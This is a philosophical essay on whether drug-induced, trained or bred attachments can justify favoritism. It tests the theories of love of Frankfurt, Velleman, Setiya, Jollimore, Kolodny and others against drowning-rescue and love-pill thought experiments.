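# Can engineered or induced attachment justify favoritism?

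## What does it mean for an attachment to justify favoring someone?

In moral philosophy, partiality (or favoritism) means giving one individual's interests more weight than the equal interests of others. Neither word implies that this is wrong. A mother who spends her evening helping her son with his homework, though the boy next door needs help just as badly, is partial to her son, and most people would think worse of her if she weren't. Philosophers have argued since antiquity about what, if anything, makes such conduct right, since it usually leaves someone else worse off. In *The Ethics of Partiality*, a survey of the debate, Lange describes a society of three people who owe one another the same basic duties. Two of them become close, and from then on the third loses out whenever those two cannot help both each other and the third.

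Most partiality stems from an attachment, which is a lasting disposition to care about a particular individual, to seek closeness to them and to feel distress at their loss. Love is its richest form. Most attachments grow unplanned out of acquaintance and shared life, but people can also create them deliberately. A drug might deepen the bond between spouses, a sect can train its members to adore its leader, breeders have selected dogs for devotion, and a company can design a companion to be devoted to whoever pays for it. If ordinary attachments can justify favoritism, the question is whether deliberately created ones can justify it equally well.

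Some accounts of attachment don't require concern for the other. *On Being Attached*, by the philosopher Wonderly (2016), describes an attached person as someone who has a fairly lasting desire to engage with a particular, irreplaceable person or thing, feels less secure when separated from it for long or at the prospect of separation, and feels more secure on getting the engagement they want. "Security" here means confidence that one is all right and can cope. The account builds on the work of the psychologists John Bowlby and Mary Ainsworth, who found that an infant forms a special bond with its main caregiver between about six months and two years of age. The infant stays near her, uses her as a base for exploring, runs to her when hurt and protests when she leaves. Wonderly also draws on this work in *Early Relationships, Pathologies of Attachment, and the Capacity to Love*. Wonderly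 accepts that the infant's bond is real attachment but denies that it is love, because an infant cannot yet value another person for that person's own sake.

Adults can have the bond without the concern, too. One of Wonderly's characters, Olivia, is obsessed with Tim, who works at the same grocer's. When she learns that he plans to apply to a college in another state, she sabotages his application because she "needs him around". Olivia has all three marks of attachment but doesn't care about Tim at all. The stricter definition given above excludes her because the dispute is about whether attachment justifies a tendency to put B's interests first, and someone who wants B close but doesn't care how B fares has no particular tendency to do that. The stricter definition also brings attachment closer to love as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Love* (2005) describes it, which is roughly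 caring about another person as the person she is, for her own sake.

### One rescue, explained and justified

Two swimmers, B and a stranger, are drowning. A is on the bank and can reach only one of them in time. Both swimmers face the same danger and have the same amount to lose. A is attached to B and saves B.

A showed partiality in saving B only if A gave B's life more weight because it was B's. If B had been much nearer than the other person, A might have saved B for that reason alone, and anyone else on that bank would have had the same reason. A defender of A's partiality therefore needs what philosophers call an agent-relative reason, one that A can have even though a passer-by who is equally able to help does not.

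A's attachment to B explains why A saved B. Whether A had good reason to choose B over the stranger is a separate question, but we use the word "reason" for both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) distinguishes three kinds of reason. An explanatory reason is why someone acted, a motivating reason is the consideration the person acted on, and a normative reason is a fact that actually counts in favor of the act. In Shakespeare's play, Othello kills his wife Desdemona because he believes she has been unfaithful. His belief is the explanatory reason, and her unfaithfulness, as he sees it, is his motivating reason. He has no normative reason to kill her, because she has been faithful.

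In the river case, A's attachment explains why A rescues B. A may be thinking only that B is drowning, which is a good normative reason to pull B out. But the stranger is drowning too, so this reason cannot settle whom A should save. A's defender has to find a fact that counts in favor of saving B and does not count equally in favor of saving the stranger. Such a fact is called a ground of partiality. It justifies favoring someone, as distinct from the cause that makes a person do it.

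The same fact can sometimes both explain an action and justify it. In another of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's examples, a finance minister introduces a tax on sugary drinks because it will reduce child obesity, which both motivates her and counts in favor of the tax. A corrupt minister introduces the same tax because her husband owns a company that makes low-sugar drinks. That fully explains her action but does nothing to justify it. Much of the dispute about love and partiality is over whether A's attachment to B helps justify favoring B, as the children's health helps justify the tax, or only explains it, as the husband's profits explain the corrupt minister's action.

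Suppose next that A felt nothing for B until last month, when somebody gave A a drug. A's attachment still explains the rescue as well as before, perhaps better, since a chemist could now fill in the details. But the drug doesn't yet show whether the rescue is justified. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Special Obligations* makes the same point about evolution. Some critics argue that people believe they owe more to family and friends only because the belief helped their ancestors survive, and that we should therefore discount it. The entry replies that a hypothesis about a belief's origin does not show the belief to be false. Natural selection may also explain why we accept the most basic rules of logic, and few people doubt those rules for that reason. So we need a further argument to get from how A came to love B to whether A has a ground for saving B.

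A does not have to think about any of this on the bank. Bagley's *(The varieties of) love in contemporary Anglophone philosophy* recalls Bernard Williams's complaint that a husband who saves his drowning wife only after checking that morality permits it has "one thought too many". The question is whether a ground exists, regardless of who looks for it or when. Even if one does, other reasons can outweigh it, so favoring B may still be wrong. For example, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows that I have an obligation to protect my dearest friend if he turns out to be a serial killer, but holds that I should still turn him in.

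### Real, one's own, and a reason

People who argue about love potions tend to conflate whether the attachment is real, whether it is A's own, and whether it gives A a reason to favor B.

An attachment is real if A actually has the disposition. Someone who fakes devotion to get an inheritance does not have it, and neither does someone whom a pill makes affectionate toward everyone in the room for an evening. Whether the attachment is real depends on what A is now disposed to feel and do, regardless of how A came to be that way. A drug that left A with a lasting concern for B, a wish to be near B and a readiness to grieve would therefore have produced a real attachment, even if some philosophers would refuse to call it love.

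It is harder to say what makes the attachment A's own. Roughly, the question is whether A speaks and acts for themselves when acting from it, or whether it is more like a compulsion A happens to have. Some philosophers think this depends on how the attachment came about, and others think it depends on whether A endorses it on reflection.

The remaining question is about grounds: does the attachment, or anything that comes with it, count in favor of putting B first?

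An attachment may be real without being the person's own, or without giving that person a reason to favor anyone. If A learns about the drug, finds that the love persists and wishes it gone, the attachment is real, but there is at least a serious doubt about whether it is A's own. Bagley discusses the philosopher Troy Jollimore's example of a man who loves a 1959 Mickey Mantle baseball card for itself, cannot help doing so and is glad that he does. Nobody has tampered with him, yet it is hard to find anything about the card that gives him reason for such devotion. Bagley concludes that the man either loves irrationally, crediting the card with a value it lacks, or does not really love it. Wonderly notes that a person can be attached to a remorseless, abusive spouse and feel worse without him, although he makes her life worse. Her attachment is real, and she may insist that it is hers, but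 whether it gives her a reason to put him ahead of anyone else remains to be shown.

Someone can also have a reason to favor a person they aren't attached to. Riley, another of Wonderly's characters, lives in California, and his sister June lives in Juneau. Both are busy, and they seldom talk. He wishes her well and would worry if she were in trouble, but he isn't drawn to her and his sense of security doesn't depend on her. If June and a stranger were both in the river, most people would still expect Riley to swim to June. A reason might also remain when an attachment is not the person's own. Suppose relatives drilled a child into worshipping the uncle who raised her. As an adult, she may disown the worship and still think she owes him something for the years of care.

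Two common arguments therefore need more premises, though either may have a true conclusion. The first, "He really does love her, so he may put her first," infers a reason for favoring her from the fact that the attachment is real. The second, "They put that love into him, so he has no reason to favor her," infers that he lacks a reason from how the attachment was caused.

### Where attachments come from

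Attachments differ in origin. A grown attachment arises through acquaintance and shared life, without anyone producing it by design. All others are engineered. An engineered attachment is induced if somebody deliberately causes it in a person who already exists and has other attitudes. It is built in if a being has the attachment, or a readiness for it, from the start because someone bred or designed the being that way. Induced attachments also differ in who induces them and whether the person agreed.

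| Origin | Example |
|---|---|
| Grown | Two colleagues share an office for ten years and become close friends. |
| Induced by oneself | A stepfather who feels little for his wife's son takes a drug that makes bonding easier, then spends the summer with the boy. |
| Induced by another, with consent | A couple whose affection is fading ask a doctor to give them the drug. |
| Induced by another, without consent | A dinner guest slips the drug into A's glass so that A will fall for him. |
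| Built in | A puppy comes from a line that breeders selected for devotion to one owner. |

The drug in these examples is imaginary, and what existing substances can do is an empirical matter.

Consent does not apply to the last row, because the puppy had no earlier values or wishes on which to base agreement or refusal. The same would be true of any creature designed to be devoted. The stepfather and the couple did have values and wishes beforehand, and could consult them.

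Some attachments are hard to classify as grown or induced. A matchmaker means two people to fall in love, but they do so mostly by getting to know each other, so their attachment looks more grown than induced. The stepfather's bond will come partly from the drug and partly from the summer, and after a few years nobody could say how much came from each. An infant's bond with its mother counts as grown because no one designed it, but evolution prepared the infant to form it. Philosophers who doubt that the line between grown and engineered attachment matters morally often start with this case.

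### What might justify favoring B, and how far

Philosophers have proposed three main grounds for A's partiality toward B. The first is A's own attitude, or the projects and commitments that give A's life its meaning. Harry Frankfurt's theory of love is roughly of this kind. The second, which Niko Kolodny defends, is the relationship A has with B but not with the stranger. The third is B's own worth and needs, which is close to what J. David Velleman thinks love responds to. The stranger has worth and needs too, so those who hold the third view usually give the relationship a supporting role. For example, it may strengthen the reasons that B's needs already give A.

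A drug could change A's attitude toward B in an afternoon, but it could not supply ten years of shared history or change B's worth. Whether an induced attachment can justify favoritism therefore depends largely on which of these three things provides the justification.

"Justified" can mean that A is permitted to favor B or that A has a duty to do so. As an example of a permission, Lange says that someone may provide two units of happiness to an old friend when the same effort would have provided five to a stranger. Because this is only a permission, helping the stranger would also have been fine. With a duty, if your sister and a stranger both need help and you can help only one, you might be required to help your sister, even if her need is less urgent. Common sense accepts both permissions and duties, but philosophers disagree about which exist. Lange cites Shelly Kagan as the most forceful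 opponent of any permission to do less than the impartial best, and W. D. Ross as one of those who recognized duties of partiality but no such permissions.

An attachment may also give B a claim to be favored. Lange notes that, on most accounts, someone who fails in a duty of this kind wrongs the person they were close to. If B survives, B can say to A, "You should have come for me", as a complaint and not only an expression of disappointment. Duty and claim usually go together, but not always. If A promised a dying friend to look after B, A may have a duty to favor B that A owes primarily to the friend.

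An engineered attachment is more likely to justify favoritism in one of these senses without the others. Suppose that the drowning B is the dinner guest who drugged A. One could hold that A may save B ahead of the stranger, deny that A must, and find it absurd for B to complain if A saved the stranger instead. Now suppose that a third person drugged A, and that B, who knew nothing about it, has come to rely on A over the years. The case for B's claim is stronger in this version, although the chemistry in A is the same.

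## Does love create reasons or answer to them?

Hanna and Ines both love their husbands. Hanna married Tom ten years ago, and her love grew out of their life together. Ines married Paul last week after two short meetings, and felt nothing for him until a drug made her love him overnight. The two women now have the same attitudes. Each cares about her husband for his own sake, would be heartbroken to lose him and is glad to love him. Ines knows what the drug did and does not want to undo it. Tom and Paul are equally decent men. Each has fallen into a river along with a stranger, and his wife can pull out only one of them.

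Philosophers disagree about Ines mainly because they disagree about what love is. On the bestowal view, love makes the beloved important to the lover and does not depend on prior reasons. On the appraisal view, love is a response to value in the beloved and can be fitting or unfitting, much as fear fits a dangerous dog but not a harmless one. On the relationship view, a relationship with a shared history justifies both love and partiality.

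### Frankfurt: the love comes first

The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt is the best-known defender of the idea that love creates reasons. In *The Reasons of Love* (2004), he discusses Williams's example of the drowning wife and argues that Williams was wrong to focus on the fact that she is the man's wife. That fact would settle very little if the man detested her and she had recently tried to murder him, or if they had married for convenience and had not shared a room since a two-minute ceremony thirty years earlier. Frankfurt thinks it matters whether the man loves her. If he does, her need for help already gives him a stronger reason than the stranger's need, and he doesn't have to find a principle as well.

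Frankfurt uses "love" more narrowly than most people do. McKeever, in *What can we learn about romantic love from Harry Frankfurt's account*, goes through the four features that he considers necessary:

- The lover wants the beloved to flourish, and not as a means to something else.
- The lover cares about this particular individual. A donor who wants to help the poor can help any poor person, but a lover cannot accept a substitute.
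- The lover identifies with the beloved, and so gains when the beloved does well and suffers when the beloved is harmed.
- The lover cannot start or stop loving simply by deciding to.

Frankfurt's list of love's features includes neither passion nor liking the person. He thinks parents' love for small children comes closest to pure love, and that romance involves too many distractions to be a good model.

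He uses his own children as an example. He loved them before they were born, when he knew nothing in particular about them, and he doesn't believe they are better than other children. They are precious to him because he loves them. If they turned out to be "ferociously wicked", he might regret loving them, but he suspects he would keep loving them. He presumes that natural selection explains why parents have such love.

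In *Taking Ourselves Seriously and Getting It Right*, Frankfurt (2005) uses the idea of volitional necessity to answer the worry that it is arbitrary to build reasons on an attitude that has none behind it. Volitional necessity is a limit on the will. A person under it cannot bring themselves to stop caring, and does not want to be able to. A drug addict may be just as unable to stop, but his craving moves him against his will, while a loving father wholeheartedly accepts that he can't stop loving his daughter. Because he can't help loving her, he can't help treating her needs as powerful reasons. In an earlier lecture, *Some Mysteries of Love* (2000), Frankfurt argues that nobody can fairly accuse such a person of being arbitrary, because what he loves is not under his control.

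That shows only that lovers can't help regarding certain facts as reasons. To show that the facts really are reasons, Frankfurt offers an argument about importance. A thing is important only if it makes an important difference. To show that the difference is important, we would have to point to a further important difference, and so on without end. Frankfurt concludes that the regress stops only at what people actually care about, so nobody can work out what Hanna should care about without starting from something she already cares about.

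On this view the origin of love seems not to matter. Love, Frankfurt writes, "can have anything as its cause". A drug would be one more cause, along with natural selection and ten years of shared breakfasts. Since Ines has the same concern for Paul as Hanna has for Tom, and is just as wholehearted, she has the same reason to save him. (Whether a love that someone else induced in her is really hers is a separate dispute.) Frankfurt allows that love can go wrong by conflicting with other loves, or by resting on a mistake about the beloved or oneself. Ines is more likely than Hanna to make such mistakes, because she has known Paul for only a week. But if she learns more about him and still loves him wholeheartedly, Frankfurt thinks there is nothing further for her to get right.

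Frankfurt says, however, that loving someone entails no special obligation to them, since they may not even know about it. So Ines's love gives her a reason to save Paul, but by itself it doesn't give her a duty to save him or give Paul grounds for complaint if she doesn't. Nor does it give the stranger's family a reason they must accept. Frankfurt concedes that when two people's loves conflict, there may be no rational way to settle the matter, and they may have to separate or fight.

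Suikkanen, in *The Possibility of Love Independent Reasons*, raises the most serious objection to Frankfurt's view that all reasons come from what a person loves. On that view, a rapist who loves neither his victim nor any moral ideal has no reason to stop. Suikkanen is more certain that the man does have a reason than of any premise Frankfurt could use to deny it. Frankfurt could reply that all human beings love certain things, such as staying alive and having some human company, but the attack needn't threaten any of those. He could also point out that the rest of us may condemn the man for harming what we love, but the man himself would still have no reason to stop.

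A follower of Frankfurt could make the weaker claim that love creates only some reasons. This is easier to defend, but it weakens the argument about importance. If some things matter whether or not anyone cares about them, it is fair to ask whether Ines's new love is the kind that can create reasons, and whether she could create reasons at will by taking more of the drug.

### Responding to a person's worth

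Another complaint is that people want to be worth loving. In *Of Soulmates and Old Spouses* (2026), Lord argues that if nothing can justify love, nobody is a fitting object of love, no matter how good they are. Frankfurt thinks it is misguided even to ask whether his children are worthy of his love, but defenders of the appraisal view take the question seriously.

Velleman (1999), in *Love as a Moral Emotion*, agrees with Frankfurt that nobody earns love by having better qualities than other people. But he thinks love responds to something real. He borrows Immanuel Kant's distinction between price and dignity. If a thing has a price, you can swap it for something of equal value and lose nothing. Every person has dignity, a kind of worth that rules out such comparisons. Because of it, we owe everyone respect, which means at least not treating them merely as tools. Velleman sees love as an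 optional and fuller response to the same worth. He calls it an "arresting awareness" of a person's value, which makes us drop our emotional defenses against that person.

Velleman gives two reasons why Hanna loves only Tom, although Tom's dignity is no greater than his neighbor's. We can see a person's worth only through how they look, talk and behave, and only some people's ways of doing so make us appreciate it. We also have limited attention to give. On Velleman's view, when Hanna says that she loves Tom for the way he walks, she means that his walk makes her appreciate a worth that everybody has.

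Whether Ines's love fits Paul then depends on what the drug did. It may have lowered her defenses, so that she saw him properly for the first time. In that case she is responding to a value that he really has, and her love is as fitting as Hanna's. But perhaps the drug produced the concern and the longing directly, without any such awareness. Velleman would then have to deny that she loves Paul, even if she can't tell the difference. (A person can have an experience exactly like seeing a table when there is no table.)

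In either case, Velleman does not think love justifies favoring someone. He agrees that a man should save his wife before a stranger, but says the reasons "have nothing essentially to do with love". If the man hesitates, his wife should ask "What about us?" rather than "What about me?", which the stranger could also ask. His reasons come from the couple's commitments, mutual dependence and shared history. He may also have a self-regarding reason, his horror at the thought of losing her, but a husband who stopped loving his wife years ago could feel the same horror. In the river case, Hanna can appeal to her ten years with Tom. Ines can appeal to her week-old vows and her dread of losing Paul, and only the dread came from the drug.

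Some philosophers think this makes love too impartial. Daniel Callcut rejects Velleman's attempt to remove the conflict between love and morality, and agrees with Williams that anyone who loves risks that conflict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a more damaging objection: Velleman explains why we love some people and not others but doesn't justify it. If Tom loses a race, it is fitting for Hanna to be disappointed, but it would be odd for her to feel the same about a stranger. Velleman can't give the obvious explanation, that she loves Tom, without arguing in a circle, because for him this emotional openness is what makes her response to Tom love and not just respect. He can reply that valuing Tom differently doesn't mean ranking him above anyone else. That is a good answer to people who want a ranking, but it doesn't explain why Hanna's disappointment is fitting.

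Kieran Setiya (2014) also thinks people are fitting objects of love because of something they all share, namely their humanity. But he disagrees with Velleman about favoritism. As Lord explains, Setiya takes love to be essentially a disposition to be partial, so whatever justifies love also justifies favoritism. On this view, Ines's love for Paul is fitting and she may save him first. Frankfurt reaches the same verdict for the opposite reason. For Setiya, Paul's humanity would have justified Ines in loving him before she was drugged, so the drug only caused her to respond to a reason she already had.

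But the stranger in the river is human too. Setiya can reply that a reason may make an attitude appropriate without requiring it. *A Temporal Relationship Theory for the Justification of Love* (Wong 2025) illustrates this sort of reason with anger. An insult makes anger appropriate, but someone who stays calm isn't being irrational. In the same way, Ines may love Paul without having to love everybody. The reply works, but it gives her only a permission to love, and that permission extends to anyone. Had the drug made her love the stranger, she would have had exactly as much justification for saving him instead. This makes it hard to show that she has a duty to save Paul, or that Paul could complain if she didn't.

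Lord tries to make the reasons for love more personal. In his example of a couple, Ifrah would be hurt to learn that Italo loves her only for a feature she shares with her romantic rival. But if only people's particular qualities justified love, Ifrah would be wrong to go on loving Italo when he grows old and becomes secretive and irritable, which seems monstrous. Lord's solution is that everyone who has dignity has it in some particular way, just as everything red is some particular shade of red. Each person's own way of having dignity gives others reasons to love them.

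Lord's appraisal view also holds that the source of someone's concern helps determine whether it is love. His belief that his kitchen table is black counts as a perceptual belief even when he is nowhere near the table, because he got it by seeing the table. Similarly, caring about someone counts as love only if it came from appreciating that person's value. If Ines's concern came straight from the drug, with no moment of appreciation, then on Lord's view she does not love Paul, even though her concern today is just like Hanna's.

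### A way of seeing the beloved

Troy Jollimore (2011) puts love somewhere between appraisal and bestowal, and regards it as largely a way of seeing. Hanna appraises Tom when she responds to good qualities he really has, such as his patience. But she also chooses to attend to them, and her attention gives them a significance that the same qualities do not have for her in other people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, her appreciation of Tom "silences" the similar merits of others. She also tends to interpret what he does in the best light, and she takes what she sees in him as a reason to favor him.

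On Jollimore's view, even drug-induced love can support favoritism. A drug could turn Ines's attention to Paul's patience, which she had been too nervous to notice. If he really is patient, her love fits him and supports favoring him. If he is only bored and the drug makes her see patience, her love doesn't support favoring him. The same test applies to Hanna, who has had ten years to notice her mistakes or get used to them.

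Wong objects to the silencing, arguing that even if our psychology leads us to overlook other people's merits, this does not show that overlooking them is reasonable. The objection is clear in Ines's case, since the stranger in the water may be as patient as Paul, and she fails to appreciate it because of a pill. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jollimore replies first that lovers can still recognize intellectually what they don't feel, and second that there is no impartial standpoint from which to see what people are really worth, so love's standpoint is one appropriate standpoint among others. The first reply seems right about most lovers. But if Ines recognizes that the stranger is just as patient, we still need to know why Paul's patience should count for more on the riverbank, and it isn't enough to say that she sees it more vividly.

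### Answering to a shared past

Niko Kolodny (2003) thinks that relationships justify love. On Kolodny's account, loving Tom partly means treating one's relationship with Tom as a reason for caring about him, and caring about both him and the relationship accordingly. This caring includes what Kolodny calls emotional vulnerability, which Wong describes as a disposition to be happy when things go well for the beloved and unhappy when they go badly.

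Ines has the vulnerability, but the relationship behind it is a week of marriage, which hardly makes sense of a devotion as deep as Hanna's. Kolodny can therefore say that Hanna's love is fitting and that the relationship behind it supports saving Tom first, while Ines's love so far lacks adequate support.

The drug itself doesn't count against her. A woman who fell just as deeply in love with her husband at first sight would be in the same position. Suppose instead that Ines and Paul had spent ten years raising children and nursing each other through illnesses before she took the drug, though she felt little for him during that time. Their history would then give her plenty of reasons to love him, even though the drug would still be the cause of her love.

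The main objection is that if love responds to a relationship, it seems not to be about the person. Derek Parfit pointed toward this when he found it odd of Williams to suppose that the drowning wife would want her husband to save her because she was his wife. She might have hoped that he would save her because she was Mary, or Jane. A defender of Kolodny can reply that what justifies an attitude need not be what the attitude is about. Hanna cares about Tom, not about their ten years together, but those years explain why it makes sense for her to care much more about him than about an equally good man she has never met.

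That reply still leaves a problem about how love begins, because people often fall in love before they have much of a relationship. Many good relationships exist only because people fell in love first.

Wong's version of the relationship view comes close to combining bestowal with appraisal, although he does not describe it that way. He draws on Kolodny and Bagley. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bagley thinks that lovers work out their values together by living them, as jazz musicians work out a musical idea by playing it. The values neither exist before the love nor simply result from it. Wong proposes that a relationship justifies love when the two people interpret its past, understand its present and anticipate its future in similar ways. They must also see alike some of the ends that shape who they are. For example, a couple who built their life around a farm gave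 the farm its importance, and their love now responds to that importance.

Hanna and Tom can easily meet this condition. Ines and Paul may hope for the same future, but they have almost no past to interpret, so her love is not yet justified in this way. One could object that many loving couples tell different stories about their marriage. A wife might remember the farm as the adventure of their lives, while her husband remembers that the work ruined his back. Wong can reply that he is looking for proper grounds for love and doesn't claim that they are necessary or sufficient conditions. This also means that Ines's love might still have some other ground.

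### The verdicts

| View | Is the love fitting? | Does it support favoring? |
|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt | Neither wife's love needs to fit anything | Yes, for both |
| Velleman | Hanna's is; Ines's is if the drug let her see Paul's worth | No, for neither; a shared history does |
| Setiya | Yes, for both | Yes, for both |
| Jollimore | Yes, if each sees her husband accurately | Yes, on the same condition |
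| Kolodny | Hanna's is; Ines's is not yet | Yes for Hanna, because of the relationship; not yet for Ines |
| Wong | Hanna's is; Ines's is not yet | His theory is about justifying love, not favoring |

Frankfurt and Setiya agree about both wives, but they would disagree if Hanna and Ines woke up tomorrow feeling nothing for their husbands. On Frankfurt's view, each would have lost the special reason that her love gave her. On Setiya's, each would still be allowed to favor her husband, or anyone else, because everyone is still human. Velleman and Kolodny would say that Hanna still has her ten years with Tom to consider, and that she may owe him something because of them. Ines would have little reason left to favor her husband beyond her vows.

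## Can causing an attachment create a reason that was not there before?

If Ines has a reason to save Paul because she loves him, and she loves him because of a drug, then anyone with the drug can apparently create reasons. Philosophers use the term "bootstrapping" for creating a reason merely by causing the attitude that supposedly supplies it, and many of them think it is impossible.

The charge comes from the study of intentions, where the philosopher Michael Bratman made it well known in 1987. Deciding to do something foolish does not by itself give anyone a reason to do it. Chang (2013), in *Commitments, Reasons, and the Will*, gives the example of intending to cut off your thumb at noon, which leaves the reasons for and against doing so unchanged. Broome (2001), in *Are Intentions Reasons?*, asks how anyone could create a reason out of nothing. Smith (2015), in *One dogma of philosophy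 of action*, quotes Broome's example of a trip to Paris. The reasons are slightly against going, but you miscalculate and decide to go. You notice the mistake soon afterwards, before you have invested anything in the trip. If your decision were itself a reason, it might tip the balance in favor of going, but Broome thinks you should obviously change your mind.

A decision can still lead to reasons indirectly. Someone who decides to go to the store and drives halfway there has a reason to finish the trip that they didn't have at home. Bratman calls these indirect results "snowball effects". But the new reason comes from the driving, not from the decision itself.

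Nobody can start loving someone simply by deciding to, which makes love look less open to abuse than intention. Frankfurt relies on this lack of direct control when he denies that lovers' reasons are arbitrary. But a person may be able to decide to swallow a pill that makes them love B. As Chang says of desires generally, we can't want something just by deciding to, but we can decide to cause ourselves to want it.

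### The pill on the riverbank

Suppose B is drowning on one side of a river and two strangers are drowning on the other, and A can reach only one side in time. A has no tie to any of them, but has a pill that would give A an immediate and lasting love for B.

Suppose each life gives A 10 units of reason to save it. (The units are invented for illustration.) The two strangers have 20 units and B has 10, so A ought to save the strangers. Now suppose that loving B would add 15. A swallows the pill, B's total rises to 25, and A ought to save B. All three people are in the same danger as before, yet A now ought to let two people die instead of one. If a second pill doubled the 15 units to 30, B would outweigh three strangers. If love added only 5 units, the pill wouldn't change what A ought to do, but it would still have created a reason. Someone who thinks that love only permits favoritism can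 say that A now *may* save B, but the case is almost as strange.

The argument against treating love as a source of reasons then goes as follows:

1. Before taking the pill, A has no more reason to save B than to save either stranger.
2. Loving someone is enough, by itself, to give the lover an extra reason to save that person.
3. The pill makes A love B and changes nothing else that bears on the choice.
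4. So by taking the pill, A creates an extra reason to save B.
5. Nobody can create a reason merely by bringing about the attitude that supposedly supplies it.
6. Since 4 and 5 conflict, and 1 and 3 only describe the case, premise 2 is false.

In a variation, B saw the danger coming and slipped A the pill an hour ago. The totals are the same. A has not manipulated A's own reasons, but B has gained priority over two other people by drugging the rescuer. We give each other reasons all the time, and B gave A one by falling in. That reason would count whatever A felt, whereas the extra 15 units depend entirely on the pill.

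### Accepting that love creates reasons

Frankfurt would reject premise 5. He allows love to have any cause, so who administered the pill makes no difference to him, as long as A now loves B wholeheartedly. He doesn't say how many strangers' lives such a love can outweigh.

*Love, Reasons, and Desire* (Drake 2020) defends a related position, subjectivism about reasons of love. On this view, a person's desires explain all her reasons to treat those she loves especially well, and having the desires love requires is enough to give her such reasons. Drake thinks love requires a desire for the other person's wellbeing for that person's own sake, and a desire to be united with them, for example as friends or partners. He notes that Frankfurt is probably an ally but never clearly says that desires explain the reasons of love.

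Critics object that a rescuer thinks about the person in the water, not about the rescuer's own desires. Drake replies that what explains a reason need not be part of it. For example, corn on the cob must have grown on a maize plant, but the plant is not part of the corn. Similarly, the rescuer's reason is that this person is drowning, and the rescuer's desires explain why that counts for more than a stranger's drowning would.

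That answers the complaint about self-absorption, but Drake admits that another case counts against his view. Xindi loves her old friend Tracy, who needs help moving on Saturday after being evicted. Xindi also wants to befriend the wealthy Emma, because she has an enormous desire for expensive gifts. If that desire is strong enough, subjectivism implies that she has more reason to spend Saturday with Emma than to help Tracy. Drake thinks this matters less than it seems to, partly because Xindi is so strange. But a suitable pill could make anyone as strange as Xindi, so her rarity does little to weaken the objection.

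Smith argues against premise 5. He points out that Bratman's original case involves someone who intends to do what they themselves judge to be worse, and he argues that we shouldn't judge all attitudes by a defective one. He thinks sound attitudes do create reasons. If I value counting blades of grass, I have some reason to count them, and others have some reason to let me. Likewise, if A "non-pathologically" loves B, A has a reason to treat B specially, even if B is not the ideal candidate, and A loses that reason when the love ends.

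But the pill case puts exactly this claim about love in doubt. Smith explains the claim by saying that loving someone is valuable, and that responding properly to this value requires treating the beloved differently. If so, A's reason comes from a general principle that was already there, and A's love brought A under it, much as making a promise brings someone under the principle that we should keep promises. This makes the new reason much less mysterious, but we then need to know which loves the principle covers. Smith leaves open what counts as pathological, so it is unclear what his view implies about either version of the pill case.

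### Consistency without a new reason

In *Have We Reason to Do as Rationality Requires?* (2005), Broome explains how an attitude can constrain us rationally without giving us a reason. Rationality requires that, if you intend an end and believe some means is necessary to it, you intend the means. This requirement has wide scope, meaning it applies to the whole "if" sentence, so you can satisfy it either by intending the means or by dropping the end. *A Problem for the Unity of Normativity* gives the example of someone who wants to poison a wealthy aunt. It would be absurd to conclude that this person ought to give her cyanide, and they would be just as consistent if they stopped wanting her dead.

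Broome shows that having a reason to do one of two things doesn't mean you have a reason to do each. You have a reason to avoid being hungry this afternoon, and you could do so by eating the lunch in front of you or by killing yourself, but that gives you no reason at all to kill yourself.

Broome writes about intentions, but one can extend his idea to love. The requirement would be that if A loves B, A gives B's interests extra weight. A can meet it by giving them that weight or by ceasing to love B, and no separate reason to save B follows. The totals stay at 10 and 20, and A should save the strangers whether A took the pill or B secretly gave it to A. A can't stop loving B in the minute available, so the only way to be consistent may be to save B. But that doesn't give A a reason to save B, just as a nephew who can't stop wanting to poison his aunt still has no reason to use cyanide.

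This blocks the bootstrapping, but it also blocks it for Hanna's love, so any reason she has to save Tom first must come from something else. The two ways of being consistent also don't always seem equally good. Bagley reports Kolodny's example of waking up to find that your child means nothing to you, although neither of you has changed in any other way. That parent would be consistent, yet something would have gone badly wrong. If the pill wore off the day after A took it, before A and B had any life together, it is hard to see what would have gone wrong.

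### Making reasons by committing oneself

Chang thinks we can create some reasons by an act of will. Committing to someone, in her sense, means willing that their interests be reasons for you, somewhat as you might stipulate the meaning of a made-up word. This commitment isn't a promise, because the other person need not know about it.

Chang uses the term "given" reasons for those that hold regardless of what we will, such as the reason not to cause unnecessary suffering. On her view, a commitment can create a reason only when the given reasons run out, which happens when neither option is better but the two aren't exactly equal, or when one is better but by no definite amount. A commitment can never reverse what the given reasons favor.

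For example, suppose Harry, whom you have been dating casually, needs a kidney. If your given reasons favor neither donating nor refusing, committing to Harry can make donating what you have most reason to do. But suppose you are an oncologist close to a cancer vaccine, and the surgery would spoil your chance of a breakthrough. Your given reasons then favor keeping the kidney, and you ought to keep it even though a commitment may create some reason to donate. Similarly, a Mafioso can't make it permissible to shoot off a rival's kneecaps by committing to it.

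On this view, A's pill creates no reason by itself, because feeling love for B is not the same as committing to B. Even if A then commits, the given reasons favor the two strangers, and A should save them. When B slips A the pill, B can't commit on A's behalf, since on Chang's view acts of will create reasons only for the person who performs them. Perhaps the drug could make A commit as well as love, but we would then have to ask whether the commitment was really A's own doing.

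If only one stranger were drowning, a commitment to B might settle the matter, at least if the two lives are not exactly equal in Chang's sense. Brunero, in *Intentions and the Bootstrapping Objection*, lists Chang and T. M. Scanlon among those who think that intentions can make such a difference only in ties. Smith also finds such tie-breaking reasonable, and it seems much less objectionable than letting an extra person die. But A might otherwise have tossed a coin, so if B slipped A the pill, B has in effect deprived the stranger of a fair chance of rescue.

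### Looking for the reason elsewhere

Philosophers who ground partiality in relationships deny premise 2. A has no history with B, and an hour of induced attachment doesn't create one, so the strangers still have the stronger claim in both versions.

Views that find the reason in the beloved give a less decisive answer. On Setiya's view, B's humanity already permits A to favor B, and the pill only leads A to act on that permission. The pill therefore doesn't create a justification from nothing. But if the permission also covers cases where the numbers are unequal, A is still permitted, after taking the pill, to save B and let two other people drown.

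If love alone is enough to create a reason, it is also unclear why the loved object must be a person. Suppose the pill makes A love Jollimore's baseball card, which is floating away while one stranger drowns. If love always adds 15 units, the card's 15 units outweigh the stranger's 10. Frankfurt can't dismiss A's love as a mere craving if A, like Jollimore's man, is glad to love the card.

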